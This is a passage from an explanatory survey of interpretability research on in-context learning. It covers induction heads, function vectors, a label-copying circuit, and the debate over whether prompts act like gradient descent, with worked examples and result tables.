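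The procedure works for any tokens A and B. Olsson and colleagues therefore identified induction heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases don't help. A one-layer transformer can't carry out the procedure, because its keys contain no information about neighbouring tokens.

The evidence that these heads matter came largely from observing models during training. The researchers measured in-context learning as the drop in loss from the 50th token of a text to the 500th. In models with two or more layers, the drop was less than 0.15 nats at first, grew to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then hardly changed. Induction heads formed in the same period. To test the connection, the researchers altered the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous token's key, which lets one layer do what induction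 heads normally need two layers to do. One-layer models then showed the same increase, and deeper models showed it earlier. In small models with only attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the drop in loss.

Olsson and colleagues' evidence for large models consists of correlations and examples, because they did not remove heads from those models. In one example, a model with 13 billion weights read lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, one head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right category, even when they shared no words with the current line. The same head also copied repeated random tokens. If many heads match on categories like this, induction could explain much more than literal repetition.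 But Olsson and colleagues also warn that other mechanisms needing two layers might form at the same time and account for more of the effect in large models. Their measure of in-context learning is also a poor guide to few-shot accuracy, because a model can get better at predicting the end of a long document without getting better at labelling a new example after seeing ten.

### One vector for a whole task

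A model might instead condense the demonstrations into a description of the task and then apply it to the test input. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested this by separating the two stages. They ran prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and saved the vector at the last arrow in a middle layer. "Plum" is a dummy, there to keep the real test input out of the vector. They then ran "Corn →" with no demonstrations and put the saved vector in place of the one at the arrow. If the stages really are separate, the answer has the form

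answer = f(test input, θ), where θ = A(demonstrations)

and θ is the saved vector, which they call a task vector.

On 18 simple tasks, this procedure kept around 80% to 90% of the models' accuracy with demonstrations. With neither demonstrations nor the vector, accuracy was 10% to 20%. The vector could also outweigh demonstrations still in the prompt. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the inserted vector came from a task that adds "-ing", the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of conflicting tasks, the model followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. All the tasks had one-token answers, and Hendel and colleagues did not explain how the network builds the vector.

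Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar vector to particular heads. They used activation patching, inserting values from a run on one prompt into a run on another, one head at a time. Everything else stays as it was, so any change in the output must come from the inserted value. For each task, they first averaged every head's output at the last position over prompts with correct demonstrations. They then shuffled the answers among the demonstrations, so that "hot" might have "small" as its opposite, and replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts:

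score of a head = p(right answer | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − p(right answer | shuffled prompt)

If the replacement raises the probability of "dirty" as the opposite of "clean" from 0.05 to 0.15, the head scores 0.10. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, the researchers took the ten with the highest average scores across tasks. The sum of those heads' average outputs on a task is its function vector. They added it to the residual stream about a third of the way up the network:

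| Model | Prompt | Alone (% correct) | With function vector (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | No demonstrations | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-J | Shuffled demonstrations | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion weights) | No demonstrations | 8.2 | 83.8 |
| Llama 2 | Shuffled demonstrations | 52.3 | 96.5 |

These averages over six tasks include only test inputs that the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of the model's few-shot ability the vector restores. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x" means', with various words in place of x, GPT-J gave an antonym 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. Adding the vector in the last layers had much less effect, so later layers must compute the answer from it.

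The function vector for a prompt is close to a weighted sum of contributions from the separate demonstrations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, blocked attention so that the last position had access to only one demonstration at a time, extracted a vector vᵢ for each, and fitted

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

In Gemma 2 2B, the sum pointed in nearly the same direction as the full vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 means the same direction). The heads usually give more weight to later demonstrations, which is one source of the order effects in few-shot prompts. They also give more weight to demonstrations that identify the task clearly. In a task that capitalises words, "Paris → Paris" is ambiguous because it also fits copying. The extra weight on clear demonstrations was greater when information from earlier demonstrations could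 reach later ones. These results fit a conjecture in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) that a task vector works like a single representative demonstration.

### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion weights. They scored every head on how strongly it showed each behaviour, disabled the highest scorers of each type by fixing each head's output at its average, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations per prompt. Disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than disabling induction heads, especially in larger models.

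Some heads are both induction heads and function-vector heads, so disabling one group can also disable part of the other. Yin and Steinhardt tested each group while sparing the top heads of the other. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads did about as little damage as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy considerably. Earlier studies had probably credited induction heads with the effects of heads that belong to both groups.

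On the loss measure that Olsson and colleagues used, however, disabling induction heads did more harm than disabling function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, though the difference shrank as models got larger. So the disagreement between the two papers is mostly about what to call in-context learning. The two mechanisms are still related. A typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than 90% of the model's heads, and many function-vector heads were induction heads earlier in training.

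### What function vectors leave out

The function vector for a relation such as antonym changes with the form of the question, so it does not represent the relation in the abstract. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted vectors for seven relations from open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the vectors from open and multiple-choice questions were almost at right angles.

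They then added antonym vectors to a prompt that mixed English antonyms with translations into French and ended with "salty". Without a vector, Llama 3.1 70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. The table shows which tokens gained most with each vector. The last column shows the results for concept vectors, which the researchers built from heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation across formats.

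| Source of the vector | Function vector (percentage points) | Concept vector (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" begin the French words "sucré" and "doux", which both mean sweet. The function vectors thus contained the language and layout of the expected answer as well as the relation. The concept vectors were more consistent but generally had weaker effects, and they did very little in prompts without demonstrations. The two kinds of vector came from largely different heads, with at most four of the top 20 for each in common in any model. These models therefore have a fairly abstract representation of "antonym", but it isn't what mainly drives their few-shot answers.

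Changing only the wording matters much less. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tried eight wordings for each of 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The vectors were calculated more simply, as the average residual stream with demonstrations minus the average without them. On the tasks where this worked best, using a vector with a different wording lowered accuracy by less than 10 points. This is compatible with the result of Opiełka and colleagues, because all the wordings of a task had the same correct next word, whereas the next word after a multiple-choice question is a bracket or a letter. Nadaf also found that the vectors worked best where the model could already do the task fairly well without demonstrations, which suggests that they mostly direct an ability the model already has.

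Function vectors are hard to interpret. When Hendel and colleagues converted a French-to-English task vector into token scores, they found words such as "English". But in Nadaf's tests, even vectors that produced the right answer more than 90% of the time gave incoherent lists of tokens.

In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the residual stream carries the task. They corrupted the demonstrations given to Llama 3 8B, then restored only part of a vector from the intact prompt. Restoring the part that lay along 68 to 73 directions, out of 4,096 dimensions, recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while restoring the rest recovered none. The restored information is therefore compact, though they do not claim to have found the full mechanism. Researchers have also extracted such vectors from plain instructions, as in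 *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025).

### From a labelled sentence to an answer

A function vector shows that a description of the task reaches the last position, but not how the model connects a test sentence with a label. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces much of that connection in three base models (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B). A circuit is a set of components that together produce some behaviour, in this case sorting sentences into two classes with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar".

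In one prompt, "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" has the label "bar", and "A gorgeous evening with old friends" has the label "foo". After more lines like these comes the test sentence, "I would not go back to that place", with an arrow after it. In Qwen3-4B, the path to the answer "bar" is roughly this:

1. The vector at each label token starts out with the identity of the label, which comes from the embedding matrix.
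2. About 20 writer heads in layers 10 to 23 carry the class of each sentence to the label after it. The vector at the first "bar" now holds both "bar" and "complaint".
3. Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 detect labels that have occurred before. Other heads collect this information at the final arrow, where it forms a repeat signal.
4. Two heads, in layers 22 and 23, write the class of the test sentence at the final arrow.
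5. About 90 reader heads in the upper layers compare that class with the keys at the label tokens. The keys of the complaints match, so the readers copy the values found there, which hold "bar".
6. About two dozen brake heads lower the score of whichever label came last.
7. Heads and MLPs in the last layers turn the result into logits.

The attention heads that read the examples work like induction heads, except that their keys encode the class of the preceding sentence instead of the preceding token. This is why the test sentence doesn't need to share any words with the examples.

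### Patching between twin prompts

Gao and Gao tested these steps with pairs of prompts that match token for token except in one place. Because the positions line up, they could copy any vector from one twin into the other and measure how much of the difference between the two answers it carried. Their measure is

margin = ln p(correct label) − ln p(other label)

so a margin of 2 nats means that the correct label is about seven times as probable as the other.

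In one pair, the twins have "foo" and "bar" swapped throughout, which reverses the correct answer. Copying the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer reproduced the reversal exactly. The paper points out that this would happen even in an untrained transformer, because the twins differ only at the label tokens, so the result is not evidence about the model. But copying only the values at those tokens in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of the effect, so the identity of the label reaches the answer mainly through the values.

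Another pair of prompts differs only in the sentence before "foo", which is a compliment in the first and a complaint in the second. This change lowered the margin by 2.87 nats, of which 2.35 came through the keys and values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29. In the eight most selective readers, copying the keys lowered the margin by 0.55 nats, while copying the values raised it by 0.10. The class of the sentence therefore affects the margin through the keys. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class moved the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the sentence's other details had almost no effect on the answer.

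### The repeat signal

Qwen gave the correct label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. Accuracy can be as low as 20% with two possible labels because the model can also output something other than either label. The difference depended on whether any label in the prompt had occurred twice. The model could correctly use a label that appeared only once, as long as the others repeated.

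The explanation involves the attention sink. When no label repeats, the readers put most of their weight on the first token. The repeat signal lowers the first token's score. In simplified form, the share of a reader's attention that goes to the matching labels is

share = n·exp(L) / (n·exp(L) + m + exp(S))

where n labels match with score L, m labels don't match and have a score of zero, and S is the score of the first token. Suppose two labels match with a score of 1, two don't match, and the first token has a score of 3. The share is 5.4 / (5.4 + 2 + 20.1) = 0.20. If the repeat signal lowers S from 3 to 1, the share rises to 5.4 / (5.4 + 2 + 2.7) = 0.54. In three of the strongest readers, adding the signal by hand lowered the first token's score, relative to the matching labels, by 1.75 to 3.65 nats.

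This part of the circuit is incomplete. The 16 detector heads account for only about half of the signal. Only a quarter to a third of the signal's effect on the answer passes through the queries of the 20 main readers, and the rest takes unidentified routes. The signal is also much weaker in Llama, which still gave a label on 67% of the prompts where none repeated, compared with 10% for Qwen.

### Readers and brakes

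Disabling 20 readers together lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, which roughly halves the odds of the correct label against the other. Disabling 20 random heads from the same layers changed it by only 0.02 nats. No single reader mattered much, and disabling the most important one lowered the margin by only 0.09 nats. Gao and Gao attribute this to the small size of each head's output. No head contributed more than 0.2 nats directly, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. Size can't be the whole reason, though, because after they disabled 17 of the 20 readers, quadrupling the output of the other three recovered only part of the loss. The 17 must have carried some information that the three lacked.

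Disabling 24 brake heads raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, compared with 0.22 for random heads. The brake heads lower the model's confidence in the right answer, but they also offset a bias in the reader heads, which give more weight to recent labels. Without the brake heads, the model is biased towards whichever label came last. They don't fully correct this, since reordering the demonstrations still moved the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts.

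The researchers also fixed the output of every head at the final arrow except those they had named. Keeping 79 of Qwen's 1,152 heads active preserved about 60% of the margin. Keeping 189 active made the margin larger than in the intact model, partly because many of the fixed heads normally reduce it. This tests only the last part of the process, because all the heads still processed the demonstrations.

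### Labels that already have a meaning

Models find ordinary labels easier to learn than flipped ones, and the circuit helps explain why. Gao and Gao labelled the same sentences with words such as "animal" and "food", first correctly and then the wrong way round. With flipped labels, the answer counted as correct is the one that follows the demonstrations. Half the sum of the model's two margins in favour of the correct answer measures how strongly it follows the demonstrations, and half the difference measures how strongly it follows the meanings of the words.

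| Qwen3 base model | Ordinary labels (nats) | Flipped labels (nats) | Pull of demonstrations (nats) | Pull of meaning (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

The pull of meaning mostly bypasses the circuit, so the readers have to outweigh it. In the smallest model, the pull of meaning and the pull of the demonstrations are about equal, so they cancel out when the labels are flipped. Both grow with model size, but the pull of the demonstrations grows faster, and more heads hold back the words' usual meanings. Readers, brakes and the repeat signal are present at all four sizes. At least in this family, larger models follow flipped labels better because the balance between these parts shifts, and there is no sign of a new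 mechanism. In the post-trained version of the 4-billion-weight model, both pulls were about 2.5 times as strong, and their ratio had barely changed.

### Limits of the circuit

The detailed account covers base models of 3 to 4 billion weights sorting short sentences into two classes, with up to 12 demonstrations. It does not cover instructions, long answers or a choice among many classes, and nobody has shown that much larger models work the same way.

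Several of Gao and Gao's predictions failed. They had fitted the attention formula to prompts with 12 demonstrations, where it described most heads well, but with 18 demonstrations its typical error was about twice the limit they had set. The heads gave the matching labels a nearly fixed total share of attention, however many there were. One reader head gave them 18% when there were six and 19% when there were nine. Gao and Gao also expected that fine-tuning on prompts with many demonstrations would strengthen the brakes, but it did not. They predicted that disabling the seven heads that contribute most directly to the answer would worsen the model's predictions by 0.3 to 0.5 nats, but the measured effect was 0.16 nats, with a margin of error that included zero.

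The circuit can't learn every rule either. The models never learned to label words by an odd-or-even rule, by their third letter or by rules about digits, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. In each case, the researchers used a simple linear test and could not find the relevant class at the final arrow. When they inserted a class signal by hand at both the label tokens and the final arrow, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. Inserting it at only one of these places had almost no effect. The rest of the circuit could apparently use the class when it was supplied, which suggests that demonstrations can attach a new label only to a distinction that the network already computes. Gao and Gao found no step that resembles fitting a rule or gradient descent, but sorting sentences into two familiar classes may not require one.

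## Does the model run gradient descent on the examples?

The circuit that Gao and Gao traced finds similar examples and copies their labels. A more ambitious idea is that the forward pass fits a rule to the examples by gradient descent, as training does. This could mean two different things. The network's vectors might hold a small temporary model, such as a line through some points, which the layers improve step by step. Or the prompt might have the effect of fine-tuning the language model itself. Most of the evidence for a temporary model comes from small networks that researchers trained for the purpose, while the fine-tuning claim is about ordinary language models.

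### One step on two points

Suppose the examples are the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the model to fit is y = wx, with a single weight w. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors:

L(w) = ½(w·1 − 2)² + ½(w·2 − 4)²

and its slope is

slope = (w·1 − 2)·1 + (w·2 − 4)·2

At w = 0 the slope is −2 − 8 = −10. Gradient descent subtracts the slope times a step size, so with a step size of 0.1, w goes from 0 to 1. For the input 3, the model now predicts 3. The value w = 2 fits both points exactly, so the right answer is 6. One step has therefore moved the prediction halfway from 0 to the right answer.

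Linear attention, the version without softmax, gives the same number without ever computing w. Its output is the sum of (q · kⱼ)vⱼ. With the inputs 1 and 2 as keys, the outputs 2 and 4 as values, 3 as the query and a scaling factor of 0.1, that is

0.1 × (2·1·3 + 4·2·3) = 0.1 × (6 + 24) = 3

Attention and one step of gradient descent give the same prediction because they compute the same sum in a different order. One step from w = 0 gives w = η × (sum of yᵢxᵢ), where η is the step size, so the prediction for a new input x is η × (sum of yᵢ(xᵢ · x)). Gradient descent adds up the examples and then multiplies by x, while attention multiplies each example by x and then adds. This also holds when each input is a long vector.

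### Networks trained on regression

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on sequences of numbers instead of text. Each sequence was a series of examples that paired a list of 20 numbers with the output of a linear function, drawn at random for that sequence. On new functions, the model's squared error, divided by 20, was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, the standard method for this problem, reaches zero error once it has 20 examples.

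Memorisation can't explain this. The model was trained on 32 million functions, but picking the best of them for each test would still give an error of about 0.2. Another version was trained on only 10,000 functions and did about as well, although the best of those would give an error of 0.5. The network must have learned a procedure for fitting functions. Garg and colleagues also trained transformers on decision trees, and these transformers did better than the standard tree-learning algorithms. The procedure a network learns can therefore be specialised for its training tasks.

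Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, asked which procedure it is for linear functions. They proved that a transformer with a few layers can carry out a step of gradient descent, or an update of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. For a single weight, ridge regression gives

w = (sum of xᵢyᵢ) / (sum of xᵢ² + λ)

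where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the two points above this is 10 / (5 + λ). With λ = 0 it is the least-squares answer, 2. With λ = 5 it is 1, exactly what one step of gradient descent gave. A single data set therefore can't tell the methods apart. With only the point (1, 2), the gradient step gives w = 0.2 and ridge regression gives 0.33, so Akyürek and colleagues compared the predictions over many random data sets.

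The closest match depended on the network's depth. For networks with one layer, it was a single step of plain gradient descent, but the fit was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. When the researchers added noise to the outputs, a deep network's predictions matched ridge regression with the optimal value of λ for that amount of noise.

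The researchers also used a small probe to look inside a trained network. It could recover the sum of xᵢyᵢ accurately from about layer 7 and the fitted weights from about layer 12, the order in which a textbook method would compute them. The probe worked much less well on a control network that did not need to learn from its examples. This suggests that the trained network computes something like the textbook quantities, but it doesn't show which method the network uses to get from one to the other.

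### A layer that performs the step

A match between predictions leaves open how a network produces them. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote down weights with which a single linear attention head performs one step, then checked whether training finds them. Each token in their set-up holds both the input and the output of an example. If the inner model starts at w = 0, the head works like this:

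- The query and key matrices pick out x and ignore y.
- The value matrix picks out −y.
- The output matrix multiplies the result by the step size, divided by the number of examples because their loss is an average.

The layer adds its output to every token. At the test input, the y entry starts at zero and collects the prediction with its sign reversed, which the last step of the network turns round. At the examples, the addition reduces each y by the amount that the inner model now predicts, so only the remaining error is left. The next layer can then repeat the operation on the errors. With the two points from before and the same effective step of 0.1:

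| Layers completed | y entry of (1, 2) | y entry of (2, 4) | Prediction for 3 | Equivalent w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 5.25 | 1.75 |

No entry in the network holds w, and the data change instead of the weight. These numbers are correct only if every example can receive information from every other. In a language model, the causal mask would stop the first example from receiving anything from the second, so the rows after the first layer would be different.

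Training did find this solution. Von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear attention layer on random regression problems, and its loss matched that of one gradient step with the best step size. After a simple rescaling, the learned matrices looked like the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. The layer and the gradient step also failed in the same way on inputs larger than those used in training. Together, these results are much stronger evidence that the layer implements gradient descent than similar predictions alone would be.

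Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, but closely matched a modified version that also transforms the inputs at each step. The researchers then moved closer to language models by giving x and y separate tokens, as in an ordinary prompt. A two-layer network learned to copy each y next to its x in the first layer and perform one gradient step in the second. The copying resembles the work of the earlier head in an induction pair. The researchers could not train the network with linear attention in the copying layer, so they used softmax there. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

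### Why one linear layer learns it

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, explained this outcome by proving that the weights with the lowest possible training loss make one layer of linear attention perform one step of gradient descent. Their proof assumes that inputs are drawn from a standard bell curve in every direction and that outputs come from random linear functions with some noise. Two other groups independently proved much the same, and one of them, Zhang and colleagues, also showed that an idealised form of training reaches those weights.

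Ridge regression gives the best possible prediction here, but it requires dividing by a quantity that depends on the inputs (5 + λ in the example). One layer of linear attention can only multiply and add, so the closest it can get is one gradient step. Even when Mahankali and colleagues used certain nonlinear functions to generate the example outputs, the best layer still took a gradient step for linear regression. The theorem therefore reflects the layer's limits as much as it describes learning from examples, and a real language model has softmax, MLPs and dozens of layers.

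Von Oswald and colleagues found that one softmax attention layer with a single head could not match a gradient step, though two heads can come close. When the attention scores s are small, exp(s) is roughly 1 + s, and subtracting one head's output from the other's removes the 1.

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, studied a single softmax layer on a task closer to labelling. The network had to sort points on a sphere into five classes after 100 labelled examples. They proved that such a layer can perform a step of kernel gradient descent, which measures how near two points are with

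k(x, x′) = exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the influence of an example fades. In this version, the step size also depends on the context, and is smaller when many examples lie close to the test input. Trained layers mostly matched this method. Some learned a different strategy, giving their attention to the most distant examples and ruling out the labels found there.

Written out, the score that the layer gives to a class is

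score = c × (sum of the softmax weights on the examples with that label)

where c is a constant. This is a vote in which nearby examples count for more, and it is also a fair description of the reader heads in Gao and Gao's circuit. For a single step, "gradient descent" and "copying labels from similar examples" can be two names for one calculation. Von Oswald and colleagues point out the same overlap with kernel smoothing, an old statistical method that weights known outputs by similarity. The reason is visible in the two-point example. At w = 0 the inner model predicts zero, so the error on each example is simply its y, and the step never has to compare a prediction with a target. The distinctive part of gradient descent, correcting the errors that remain, begins with the second step.

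### The claim that prompts fine-tune GPT

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the bolder claim that ordinary pretrained models implicitly fine-tune themselves on the demonstrations. Their derivation starts with what training does to a weight matrix W₀. For each training example, gradient descent adds the product of an error signal eᵢ and the input xᵢ. On a new input x, the changed matrix gives

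(W₀ + sum of eᵢxᵢᵀ) x = W₀x + sum of eᵢ(xᵢ · x)

The last term has the form of linear attention, with the old inputs as keys and the error signals as values. Dai and colleagues then read the equation in the other direction. They take an ordinary attention head with query q at the last position and drop softmax and the division by √d, which leaves linear attention. Only after this step does the output split into a part from the test input and a part from the demonstrations:

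output ≈ (sum over the test input of vⱼkⱼᵀ) q + (sum over the demonstrations of vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

output ≈ (W_zero + ΔW) q

W_zero stands for the head's behaviour without demonstrations, and ΔW looks like an update to it.

With softmax, the two parts don't separate, because the weights on all the tokens must sum to one. Demonstrations therefore take weight away from the test input as well as adding their own contribution. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that real attention may be more complicated than their approximation. More fundamentally, the derivation doesn't show that the values vᵢ are error signals, or that adding ΔW lowers any loss. Every linear attention layer has a ΔW of this form, even one with random weights. Even if a prompt can be rewritten exactly as a change to the weights, that change need not be a step of gradient descent.

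The case therefore rests on the experiments. Dai and colleagues took two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights and used up to 32 demonstrations from each of six classification tasks. They either put the demonstrations in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on them, one at a time and in the same order, changing only the key and value matrices. Then they took the questions that fine-tuning had corrected, meaning those that the model got wrong before and right afterwards, and counted how many of these the prompted model also got right. The average was 85.6% for the smaller model and 89.4% for the larger. The results for the smaller model were:

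| Task | No demonstrations (% correct) | Fine-tuned (% correct) | Demonstrations in prompt (% correct) | Fine-tuning's corrections also made by prompting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 70.5 | 73.9 | 92.7 | 91.8 |
| Film reviews, five grades (SST-5) | 39.3 | 39.5 | 45.0 | 66.7 |
| Film reviews (MR) | 65.9 | 73.0 | 89.0 | 97.1 |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 72.6 | 77.8 | 90.0 | 87.2 |
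| News topics (AG News) | 46.3 | 65.3 | 79.2 | 83.1 |
| Does one statement follow from another (CB) | 37.5 | 55.4 | 57.1 | 87.5 |

The overlap in the last column is less impressive when compared with the accuracy in the column before it. On SST-2, the prompted model correctly answered 92.7% of all questions and 91.8% of the questions that fine-tuning had corrected. A method unrelated to fine-tuning could have produced that overlap just by being accurate. On SST-5 and CB, the overlap is well above the accuracy, but the questions that a little fine-tuning can correct may be the easier ones, and CB has only 56 test questions.

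The accuracies are also evidence against the claim. On SST-2, fine-tuning added 3.4 points and demonstrations in the prompt added 22.2. Part of this gap may exist because the researchers picked the set of demonstrations that worked best in the prompt, but it is still hard to describe two procedures with such different results as the same.

Dai and colleagues also compared how prompting and fine-tuning changed the output of the models' attention layers. The two sets of changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger, against roughly zero for random changes. This is weak evidence that prompting and fine-tuning work the same way, because any two procedures that respond to the same text may produce somewhat similar changes.

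### Untrained models score as well

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with a better control, a model with random weights, which can't learn from a prompt at all. Across five of the tasks, the similarity of the changes in attention output averaged 0.09 for both the trained and untrained models. A model with trained embeddings but random layers scored slightly higher, at 0.12. The measure therefore doesn't detect an ability that the model acquired in pretraining.

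The results for the attention weights are more mixed. On a corrected measure of how these weights change, the trained model averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15. The trained model scored clearly higher on three of the five tasks and slightly lower on the other two. So training makes prompting and fine-tuning somewhat more alike in where the heads direct their attention, but does not make the outputs more alike.

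Deutch and colleagues also found a fault in the original measure, which rescaled every vector to length one before calculating the change. Suppose a vector starts as (1, 0, 0). Prompting adds (0, 1.73, 0) and fine-tuning adds (0, 0, 1.73). These changes are at right angles, so their similarity should be zero. After rescaling, the vectors become (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.87). Subtracting the start leaves (−0.5, 0.87, 0) and (−0.5, 0, 0.87), whose similarity is 0.25. That is higher than either average Dai and colleagues reported. Without the rescaling, the average for the smaller model in the repeated experiment fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

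Their other objection is about the direction information moves. To fine-tune layer 5 of a 24-layer model, the training program has to compute how a change there would affect the final loss, which it does by working backwards from the output through layers 24 to 6. During a forward pass, layer 5 can only use what layers 1 to 4 have computed. Deutch and colleagues call this constraint layer causality. A single forward pass therefore can't perform the ordinary layer-by-layer fine-tuning of the whole network that Dai and colleagues describe. The toy constructions avoid this problem because the gradient of a small linear model doesn't depend on later layers.

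To see whether a different kind of fine-tuning would fit better, the researchers updated each layer separately. They read a prediction from each layer's output, much as the logit lens does, and trained the layer to improve that prediction. Over the six tasks, this raised the similarity in attention output from 0.10 to 0.17 and the similarity in attention-weight changes from 0.27 to 0.34. These scores are still low, and the new method's larger updates may account for some of the increase. All the tests used one model with 1.3 billion weights.

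### What some weights can do and what pretrained weights do

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the debate had mixed up two hypotheses. The first is that a transformer can have weights that make it perform gradient descent on its examples, which the regression studies establish. The second is that pretraining on text produces such weights. A network trained only on lists of inputs and outputs from one family of functions is poor evidence for the second hypothesis, because it is trained directly to learn from examples, whereas a language model acquires that ability while learning to predict ordinary text.

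Their arguments against the second hypothesis vary in strength. They calculate that more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices of von Oswald and colleagues' construction would be zero in a model as wide as LLaMA-7B, and show that the real matrices have far fewer entries close to zero. But rotating all the vectors would fill in those zeros without changing what the layer computes, so the count is weak evidence. A better objection is that the construction divides by the number of examples, which can vary between prompts while the weights stay fixed. Softmax performs a similar division, but not the same one.

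Shen and colleagues also raise the objection about the order of the examples. Order has no effect on ordinary gradient descent, which adds up the slopes from all the examples before it changes the weights. Deutch and colleagues reply that this is easy to fix by updating after each example, as Dai and colleagues had done. With the conflicting points (1, 2) and (2, 0), starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, using (1, 2) first gives w = 0.2 and then 0.12. In the reverse order, w stays at 0 and then becomes 0.2. The later example has more influence, as it often does in a prompt.

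The size of the order effect is harder to reconcile with gradient descent. Shen and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B with eight news examples in ten different orders. The output probabilities varied considerably more when the examples were in the prompt than when they fine-tuned the model on them, even with stochastic gradient descent and Adam, which both depend on order. The model's ten most probable next tokens also overlapped more between two prompts with the same examples in different orders than between prompting and fine-tuning.

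Fine-tuning on eight examples left the model with 42% accuracy on news topics, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%. However, the researchers trained on the examples 200 times over, and nobody claims that one forward pass does the equivalent. Overfitting may partly explain the poor accuracy, which makes this a less direct test than the single pass that Dai and colleagues used. Still, in both comparisons, prompting got more out of a few examples than fine-tuning did.

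### The claim that survives

These results leave little support for the idea that a prompt fine-tunes the language model in the ordinary sense, but they don't rule out a small inner model. Shen and colleagues tried updating only the value matrix of a single layer, which did not match prompting either, but they could not test every possible part of the network. The measures Deutch and colleagues used assume that every layer takes part, so they could miss a process confined to a few layers.

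Clear evidence for an inner model would look like the table for the two points. The vectors at the examples' positions would first represent the targets and later the remaining errors, and changing an error by hand would shift the final answer by the predicted amount. Numerical functions would be a better test of this than the sentence sorting that Gao and Gao studied. The Qwen3 models that Akata and colleagues tested on random curves came close to Gaussian-process regression, much as the deeper toy networks came close to ridge regression and least squares. But several procedures besides gradient descent could lead to the same predictions.

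Even if a language model does contain an inner model, that would explain only part of what prompts do. An inner model that starts at w = 0 can learn only from the examples, so it would learn nothing useful from randomly labelled film reviews. Yet language models often label reviews well after such prompts. Gradient descent could still be involved if the inner model started from something better than zero, but most of the success would then come from that starting point, which pretraining would have to supply.

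## Can a prompt be rewritten as a change to the weights?

Dai and colleagues had to replace softmax attention with linear attention to turn a prompt into a weight change. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact version that works with ordinary attention and any prompt. It leaves the attention weights alone and changes the MLP that follows. The result is easy to prove, but it is less clear how much it explains, because fine-tuning a model on the text of a prompt often has a very different effect from prompting the model with that text.

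### Moving the context into a matrix

Consider the vector that reaches the MLP at the last position of a prompt. Call it a′ when the whole prompt is present, and a when the model receives only the test input, without the context before it. The MLP first multiplies this vector by a matrix W, and its later steps depend only on the product. A patched matrix W + ΔW therefore gives the same MLP output without the context if

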